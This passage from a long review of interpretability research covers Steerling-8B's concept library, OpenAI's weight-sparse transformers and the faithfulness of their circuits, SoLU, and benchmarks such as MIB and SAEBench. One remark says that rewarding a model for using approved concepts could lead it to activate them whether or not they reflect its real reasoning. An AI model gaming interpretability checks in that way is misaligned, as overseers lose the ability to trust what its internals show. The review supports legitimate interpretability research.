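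Steering may also be less predictable than the sum suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) of Columbia University trained a single direction that steered language models towards four different tasks, depending on its strength. He also found two directions that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt did not test Steerling, and his results don't affect its last step, which is linear by design. But steering acts on earlier layers, which are not linear, so a direction labelled "investing" might have a different effect at another strength or when combined with other concepts.

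### Larger models

Guide Labs argues that the method should suit the largest models, because a library of fixed size would make up less than 1% of their parameters. That is reasonable for a fixed library, but a more capable model may need a larger one. Each known concept in Steerling takes two lists of 4,096 numbers, so the whole library takes about 276 million parameters. The company hopes to reach millions of concepts, and one million named concepts would take about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as the entire model has now. It could compress them, as it already does with the unknown concepts. In a small test, compressing the unknown concepts saved parameters with no measured loss of performance, but lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

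Steerling's training also shows that small experiments can mislead. In tests at 1.5 billion parameters, hiding more of the text as training went on worked slightly better than hiding a random share. In the full run, this schedule seems to have hidden too much, and Steerling's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak before recovering in the second phase. The small tests also hadn't revealed the growing overlap between known and unknown concepts.

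Guide Labs stopped training Steerling after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. It did not use rewards to train the model to reason or carry out long tasks, as developers of the largest models do. The company suggests that future rewards could depend on which concepts a model uses to make a decision. That might help people control the model, but it would also give the model a stronger incentive to activate the approved concepts whether or not they reflect how it reached the decision.

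## OpenAI's language models with most weights set to zero

Steerling-8B's named concepts make the last step of its computation readable, but not the 32 layers before it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the layers themselves readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero. A weight sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so a weight of zero means there is no connection. The researchers measured the trade-off directly by varying the number of connections and testing how well each model predicted text and how much of the model a person would have to read to understand a simple behaviour.

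### Why ordinary neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit in a network that becomes active when certain patterns appear in the input. Ideally, each neuron would respond to one thing, such as French text, but many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so seeing that a neuron is active reveals little about what the model is doing. One possible reason neurons respond to several things is superposition, where the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some neurons must then respond to more than one concept.

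Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in tiny networks that had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a fully active feature also registers as each of its neighbours at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72°). This interference does little harm if two features are rarely active together, and the arrangement lets the network store three more features.

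If large language models do the same, there is good reason to expect a trade-off, because a network that gives every concept its own neuron has to drop some concepts or have many more neurons. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from toy networks doesn't establish how far this applies to real ones. Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to rewrite that activity as a few active features.

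### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained models resembling GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the units to be active at a time.

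To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour) that could do it. Their pruning program removed as many units as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which is roughly the loss when a model gives the correct token a probability of 86%. It removed a unit by freezing it at its average activity, so that the unit no longer responded to the input.

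Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks, where fewer is better. They measure performance by prediction loss on Python code in general. They acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, so they also picked three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each.

### How a model closes a string

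The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass information, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

In the first step, an early layer uses two neurons to label the tokens. One detects quotation marks of either kind, and the other distinguishes double marks from single ones. With simplified values, their activity looks like this:

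| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quotation mark | 1 | +1 |
| Opening single quotation mark | 1 | −1 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 |

The second step uses an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. At the end of the string, the head uses the quote detector to locate the opening quotation mark and copies its quote type, +1 or −1. A positive number makes the model predict a double quotation mark, and a negative number a single one.

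A programmer could have written this procedure. The circuit still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers removed everything else. Removing the circuits they found generally caused a severe drop in performance on the tasks. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could plausibly work out everything they do. However, some nodes in the circuit also respond to other things in Python code, so sparse training has reduced the mixing of concepts but not eliminated it.

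### A failure predicted from the circuit

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it sits inside another list. The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Because the circuit takes an average instead of counting, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. Suppose the model has seen 20 tokens. One opening bracket gives an average of 1/20, or 0.05, and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But if a nested list runs to 40 tokens, its two brackets also give 0.05, and the model should close it with one bracket instead of two. (These numbers are invented, but the real circuit has the same weakness.)

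The full model, with nothing removed, did make this mistake on long lists. The researchers also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which led the model to predict two closing brackets. The long-list mistake also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which have no limit on weights.

This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used their explanation to predict behaviour they hadn't used to develop it. But the explanation took more work than the simple diagram suggests. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 connections. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task. They could only partly interpret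 their third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a string or a set.

### What sparsity costs

The researchers compared sparse and dense models with the same prediction loss and pruned both in the same way. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. A dense model can therefore be much harder to interpret than a sparse one that predicts text equally well.

When the total number of weights stayed fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, which is movement along the frontier. Larger models improved the frontier itself. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both the loss and the circuit size. Each neuron then had fewer connections, and there were more possible places to put them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers,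 takes this as a sign that models could become both more capable and more interpretable. Training for longer helped less because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The main drawback of sparse models is the computation they require. Gao and colleagues say they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, to train and to run. The comparison at equal loss therefore doesn't show that a model can be made interpretable without sacrificing performance, because a developer could have trained a much better dense model with the same amount of computation.

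A model made mostly of zeros takes a lot of computation, even though multiplying by zero contributes nothing. The paper's appendix explains that graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered irregularly through a matrix don't form blocks, so a program has to multiply the zeros as well or use the slower part of the chip. Using the slower part takes less time when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but the researchers' training software couldn't yet take advantage of this. Training also requires calculations involving the weights set to zero, to determine which of them should become nonzero again.

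Better software could make sparse models more efficient, and the researchers consider many of these problems tractable, but they don't expect the gap to close. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that carries individual weights to the right place. They conclude that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" (those of the most advanced AI systems). They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still listed this as a challenge.

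Gao doesn't present the models as replacements for ordinary ones. In the forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the training expense a "terrible cost" and accepts the downside of having to train new models because the resulting circuits are so clean.

### Whether the circuits are really the model's own

A pruning program that searches for a small circuit might find one that does the task but isn't used by the full model. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, as part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. He trained his own sparse models on simple stories. On two of the three tasks, their circuits were smaller than a dense model's, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller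 margin.

Drori then turned a pronoun task into nonsense by making the correct word "is" instead of "he" after a man's name, and "when" instead of "she" after a woman's name. The pruning program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, even though the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the size of a circuit carries some information, but finding a small circuit that does a task doesn't prove that the model does the task that way.

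In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". All the examples used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. Yet many pruning runs produced circuits that always failed on such sentences. Someone studying one of those circuits would have learned a method that the model doesn't mainly use.

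Drori blames the pruning rather than sparse training. His version set removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. He suspects that using averages gives more faithful but larger circuits, and with averages his pronoun task took about 100 nodes. His results do little to undermine the bracket-counting explanation, since Gao and colleagues confirmed its predictions on the full model. But his results make the 16-fold figure a less certain measure of how much easier the models are to understand, because some of the circuits behind it may be unfaithful.

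One way to avoid the problem is to study weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, a rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, apply to no more than half of the text, and keep working on text the language model hadn't seen. These are the shares of nonzero weights with a reliable rule:

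| Model | Training text | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | General text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The sparse one had about six times the other's share of readable weights, which supports the claim that sparse training makes a model easier to understand. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a meaning the rules couldn't express, since the rules could refer only to nearby words and symbols. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers.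 Separate rules for its incoming weights pick out numbers with one, two or three digits, but they don't explain what the model then does with them.

### Bridges to existing models

Sparse models might help people understand the best dense models even if they can't compete with them. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between the two. At each layer, one half of a bridge translates the dense model's internal activity into the sparse model's, and the other half translates it back.

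Training penalises errors in translating between the two models. It also runs text through the first layers of one model, across a bridge and through the remaining layers of the other, and rewards predictions that match the dense model's. This is meant to make the two models carry out similar computations at the same depth, which training them only to give the same answers wouldn't ensure.

The researchers tested the bridges on two small four-layer models. They gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark, and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single mark. They then translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had the expected effect on the dense model, but a weaker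 one. In these two examples, which the researchers picked by hand, the sparse model's channels seem to correspond to something the dense model uses. The researchers suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour in a large model, such as deception, which would take less computation than explaining everything the model does.

Others have tried to make an existing model sparse directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

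W ≈ A × B

The product passes through a set of intermediate units. Each unit has only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can remove it and see what changes, as they would with a neuron in a sparse model. The team, from IQuest Research and several universities, replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small. After some further training, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the sparse model.

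That is a large saving, but it depends on GPT-2 already having been trained. The models in this comparison were also far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest, keeping about a third of their weights rather than one in a thousand. Equal loss therefore doesn't mean that the method produces equally readable circuits with much less training. The largest model the researchers tried was Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, and they replaced only one matrix in it. They also warn against assuming that each unit works independently or has only one meaning.

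Making a trained model sparse can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that leaves fewer connections in a model's attention layers. On two tasks, the important connections in the sparse GPT-2 had a limited overlap with those in the original, though more than chance would predict. The paper treats this reorganisation as an expected result of sparse training. It is good for people who plan to use the new model, but a drawback for anyone trying to learn how the original works.

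### SoLU and limits on active neurons

Three years before OpenAI's paper, Anthropic had tried to make neurons readable without removing any weights. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the formula that determines how active each neuron is. Their version, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a share that is largest for the largest inputs:

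SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If four neurons receive the inputs 4, 1, 4 and 1, their activities become about 2, 0, 2 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, each activity becomes ¼. A concept that strongly activates one neuron therefore survives, while one spread thinly over many neurons almost disappears. This encourages the network to represent concepts with their own neurons.

On its own, SoLU hurt performance about as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a step that rescales the whole layer's activity. With that step, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

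The researchers then looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and judged within two minutes whether one idea explained most of them. In all but the largest model, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to 60%, with little apparent loss of performance. The gain in interpretability may be smaller than it appears, because the rescaling step can also restore weak activity that SoLU has suppressed. The network may therefore have kept many concepts spread across neurons at levels too low for people to notice, which would make some concepts easier to read and others harder. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their test because it covered only strong activity, where a neuron can seem to have one meaning even if it has several.

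The gain was also much smaller in the largest model, from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that is a difference of about five, which could easily be chance. The researchers had insisted on equal performance partly because they thought asking companies to spend millions of dollars more on training for interpretability would be "a tough sell".

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) replaces SoLU's gradual suppression with a strict limit. Each layer of the main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can affect the output at each token. The rest are set to exactly zero, so no weak activity remains for a later step to restore. To test whether a neuron has a clear meaning, the researchers had a language model describe it and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time,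 compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach that loss. Using 35 models, the researchers fitted a formula for how loss depends on layer width and the number of neurons allowed to be active. According to the formula, lowering the limit on active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The researchers suggest that large models could therefore be sparse without performing worse. However, the formula comes from five-layer models trained on short children's stories, and SoLU's benefit also looked dependable until Anthropic tried it at 64 layers.

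## Attempts to score interpretability with a benchmark

Measuring a trade-off requires measuring both sides. Performance has standard tests, but the cases so far have used different measures of interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list, how well a concept's label fits, or the number of connections in a circuit. A list of ten rules and a circuit of nine connections have no common scale, so these figures can't show whether a lender or a language-model developer gave up more performance for the same amount of understanding. A benchmark, a fixed set of tests that everyone uses, could in principle provide that scale.

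### Three kinds of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of interpretability by who takes part and how realistic the task is. In the most direct test, experts do their real work. If a model is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should check whether doctors who use it make better diagnoses or notice more of its errors. An important comparison is how much explanations written by people would have helped. Such tests are slow and require expensive experts.

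A cheaper test uses a simplified task that doesn't require experts, so hundreds of people can take part. Researchers might show someone a loan applicant's record and an explanation of the model, then ask them to guess the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. They can also ask what would have to change for the applicant to get a different answer. The judges in the FICO contest did something similar when they had to work out a model's prediction from a partial explanation.

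The easiest test to run involves no people. Researchers score models on a formal proxy for interpretability that a computer can calculate, such as the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also ask how researchers could use sparsity to compare a model that relies on a few features with one that relies on a few typical examples. Circuit size and most of Steerling's measures are also proxies of this kind.

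### An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms

How well people can simulate a model may not predict how well they can use it, though simulation seems a reasonable test of understanding. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments at Microsoft Research in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

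The first experiment had 1,250 participants, split at random into five groups. One group had no model. The others had a linear regression with either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two regressions made the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. Participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price.

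People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this, but they corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't see them. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

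The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistakes better than similar participants had earlier. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between visible and hidden weights nearly disappeared.

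The hidden model was as simple as the visible one, so these experiments test the effect of showing people a model's workings, not of complexity. They are strong evidence that a model can be easy to simulate without helping people catch its errors. They also suggest that a benchmark score would partly measure how the model is presented, since a short note changed the result.

### Teachers, property workers and random forests

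*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models that differed in complexity. The New York University team ran two studies with 168 people each. In one, people who worked in schools used models that predicted whether Portuguese students would fail. In the other, people who worked in property used models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

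Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. Some of the forests came with explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Participants predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the feature that most influenced its predictions overall.

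Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Participants did worst at naming the decision tree's most important feature. They often chose the feature at the top of the diagram, even though they had been told in the instructions which features mattered most.

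This is good evidence that a tree diagram or a formula doesn't automatically help its users, but weaker evidence that black boxes are equally understandable. Each person answered one question of each kind per model, and with 160 answers per group, the studies could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points. Everyone also saw a summary of which features mattered most to the model, so even the forest without SHAP came with an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that some participants misunderstood the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown.

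Both studies also measured performance, and in each the best black box and the best interpretable model were about one point apart in accuracy. But a tax office that can inspect only a quarter of all houses cares more about how many of the top-ranked quarter are actually expensive. On that measure, XGBoost, the best black box for houses, scored 85% and the best interpretable model 78%. Participants never used XGBoost. They used a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. The housing study therefore didn't measure how well people understood XGBoost, and an estimate of the trade-off would need that.

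Neither team tested experts on real decisions. Bell's participants came from suitable professions, but no student's tutoring depended on their answers.

### MIB and the search for circuits

Most interpretability benchmarks for neural networks don't use human participants. They usually score the methods researchers use to interpret a network, rather than the network itself. A high score means that a method finds something in a model, but it doesn't show that the model is easier to understand than another one.

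Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a team based mostly at universities, present a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with two tracks. The first is for methods that look for circuits. In one task, a language model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A method ranks the model's connections by importance for this task. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked connections and gives all the others the values they would have had for a different sentence, one with another correct answer. It then calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

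f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other sentence's answer, and "nothing" means that every connection has its replacement value. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. MIB repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages how far the results are from 1. A perfect method would score 0, and choosing connections at random scores about 0.7.

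The best method overall was a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Replacing every connection in turn takes too long in a large model, so this method estimates the effect of each replacement from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Mary and John task in four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, it scored 0.22. Methods that choose whole components instead of single connections did worse.

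A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may still contain the wrong connections, as Drori's experiments with nonsense tasks suggested. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a further model to do the Mary and John task with a circuit they knew in advance. The AUC in this table measures how reliably a method ranks the planted circuit's connections above the others:

| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) | AUC on the planted circuit (1 is best) |
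|---|---|---|
| Replacing every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients, best version overall | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, slower version | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The method that came closest to GPT-2's behaviour did worse than random choice at finding the planted circuit. Information flow routes, which looks for similar activity instead of testing causes, did badly on GPT-2 but tied with the overall winner on the planted circuit. One artificial model is not enough to rank the methods, and the researchers used fewer examples for the first method, which is slow. But these results are a good reason not to treat faithful behaviour as proof that a method has found the mechanism.

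### MIB and the search for variables

The second track tests whether a method can find a particular piece of information inside a model. To add 17 and 25, people carry a one because 7 + 5 is more than 9. If a language model does the same, some part of its activity should record the carried one. The method identifies a candidate part, and the benchmark replaces that part's value with the one it has when the model adds 30 and 47, which needs no carrying. If the method identified the correct part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

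These are scores for three pieces of information, averaged over a model's layers:

| Method | Position of the right answer (Gemma 2) | Country of a city (Gemma 2) | Carried one (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 | 49 | 38 |
| All activity at that point | 44 | 49 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because researchers train it on swaps like these to find the right directions in the model's activity. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features is fairer because the same procedure selected both. The features did no better than neurons, even though researchers developed sparse autoencoders because neurons are hard to interpret.

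The low scores for the carried one are hard to interpret. The methods may have missed it, or the models may add numbers in some other way. Mueller and colleagues consider both possible.

Other research teams have since competed on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Non-linear methods produced substantial improvements in the second track. Their greater flexibility could help them find information that a model stores in a complicated way, but it also makes it easier for them to construct a variable that the model doesn't use.

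### The loss from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns a model's activity into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from that list. The basic version works like this:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activity at one layer, h is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction. The weights W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D come from training, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. Training reduces

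‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Like other post-hoc explanations, these features don't affect performance if researchers only read them. But they can't explain anything that the reconstruction leaves out. To find out how much that matters, researchers replace the model's own activity with the reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much the predictions deteriorate. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

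(H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H\* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when the activity is set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the share recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%. The score is this high mainly because setting a whole layer to zero ruins the model. The rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 still means the model gives the correct tokens about 18% less probability.

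In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed a more informative unit. They asked how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as the original model does with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place. They built an autoencoder with 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the older measure, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

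That figure describes one autoencoder and a model that developers have long since surpassed. In the same experiments, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. A more capable model may therefore be harder to describe this way unless the autoencoder grows with it.

### Why better reconstruction didn't always mean better features

For years, researchers judged a new autoencoder mainly by how well it reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. This is a flawed proxy for interpretability, because an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible state of the model its own feature. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

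In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in practice. The group, which included independent researchers and staff of Decode Research and Anthropic, trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and specific features at several levels, was worse at reconstruction than two of its main rivals, but it came first on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active features.

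The penalty on active features helps explain the difference. When a text mentions a pig, an autoencoder could activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. It can reduce the penalty by using the "pig" feature to represent both, and the "mammal" feature then comes to mean "mammals except pigs". The reconstruction is just as good, but someone who relies on the label "mammal" will miss texts about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger autoencoders generally rebuilt activity better and had features that were easier to describe, but in most designs this kind of gap also got worse.

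Some of the replacement measures turned out to be unreliable too. David Chanin, who had helped create SAEBench, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommended abandoning two. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that confuses two things, such as a person's profession and gender, and tests whether removing the autoencoder's gender features corrects the classifier. The other, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves others intact. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

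Chanin tested the measures on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on it and added a perfect one that contained the true features. The perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal. These two measures are among the five on which Matryoshka had come first, so there is now less evidence for its lead.

The most reliable measure tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept, such as the language of a text, from a few features. The improved version uses 113 data sets instead of the original five, but it was still poor at separating variants of one design. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders three times each, with different random starting points. On several measures, a different variant scored best each time, so a team that ran the test once could easily mistake a chance result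 for an improvement.

### The case against a single score

Karvonen and colleagues don't combine their eight measures, because any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. The New York apartment experiment shows how much the weighting can matter. The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to simulate, but people corrected the price of the odd apartment better when the weights were hidden. Someone who combined the two results could make either version score higher by changing how much each result counted.

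Different people also need different things from the same model, and a rule count doesn't reflect this. A rejected loan applicant wants to know the reason for one decision, while a regulator may want to check for patterns of discrimination across thousands. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that needs depend on time and expertise. A doctor at a bedside may have seconds to read an explanation and a scientist may have days, and experts may prefer a larger model that includes facts they already know.

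Developers can also improve a proxy without improving understanding. OpenAI's 2024 paper describes a feature that became active after "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic test gave the explanation "stop" a high score because it covered every case in which the feature was active. The test gave too little weight to the other uses of "stop", where the feature was inactive. This problem gets worse as features become more specific. Steerling's concept contribution has a similar weakness.

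In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of their autoencoders at random values and trained only the rest. When a classifier could use five features to recognise a concept, the partly random autoencoders scored only 3% to 8% lower than fully trained ones. Replacing the model's activity with their reconstructions also increased the prediction loss only modestly. Another version, whose features could move slightly from their random starting points, sometimes did better than the fully trained autoencoders. Either the tests are too easy or the training achieves less than people thought, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

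Those autoencoders were partly random, but the language models they were applied to had been trained. In a 2025 paper, Heap, Lawson and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and they put the result in the title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so a plausible description of a feature doesn't prove that researchers have found something the network learned.

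All these problems would be easier to solve if researchers could compare an explanation with the true mechanism, but they seldom know the true mechanism in a trained language model. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two training runs of the same autoencoder share only about 30% of their features, and nobody has a set of correct features to show which run was more accurate.

### Answers that researchers can check

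Researchers can plant a mechanism themselves so that they know the correct answer, as Mueller and Chanin did. This exposed failures that ordinary tests had missed, including the perfect autoencoder's poor score. But a planted mechanism may not resemble what a large model learns by itself. A test that looks sound on one artificial model can also fail on another. When Chanin varied the artificial data, the correlation between scores on the spurious correlation removal test and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

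Testing an explanation by prediction doesn't require an answer key. Someone with a correct explanation should be able to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Gao and colleagues, for example, used their bracket-counting circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists. An explanation that only describes familiar examples would be unlikely to pass such a test, but one that passes could still be wrong about situations nobody has tried.

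Some SAEBench tests measure whether features can be used to repair a model, which is closer to what many users want. One changes a model's features so that it places Paris in Japan, then checks that its answer for the language Parisians speak is still French. Another tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge while preserving other knowledge. These tests give clear results that researchers can compare with those of simpler methods, which have often outperformed sparse autoencoders. Chanin cites studies in which ordinary logistic regression recognised concepts better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and in which a written instruction steered a model better than autoencoder features did.

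Repairing a model doesn't prove that someone understands it, though, because they can change its behaviour with a written instruction while knowing nothing about its internal workings. Repair is best treated as a test of whether an explanation is useful, and prediction in new situations as a test of whether it is correct.

These tests are evidence against the claim that interpretability can't be measured at all, but they don't produce a single score for it. Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with five dimensions for judging claims about a network's mechanisms. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had suggested a broader approach, a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well a method helped people with a task, such as how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

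Filling in the cells would be expensive, because each one needs an experiment with people who do that work. But a single row would be enough to measure the trade-off for one purpose. A hospital could compare several models' accuracy with the share of their errors that its doctors catch, and see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the model whose errors doctors catch most often. The result might differ for a bank, or for the hospital's researchers.

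## Small networks explained with group theory and proofs

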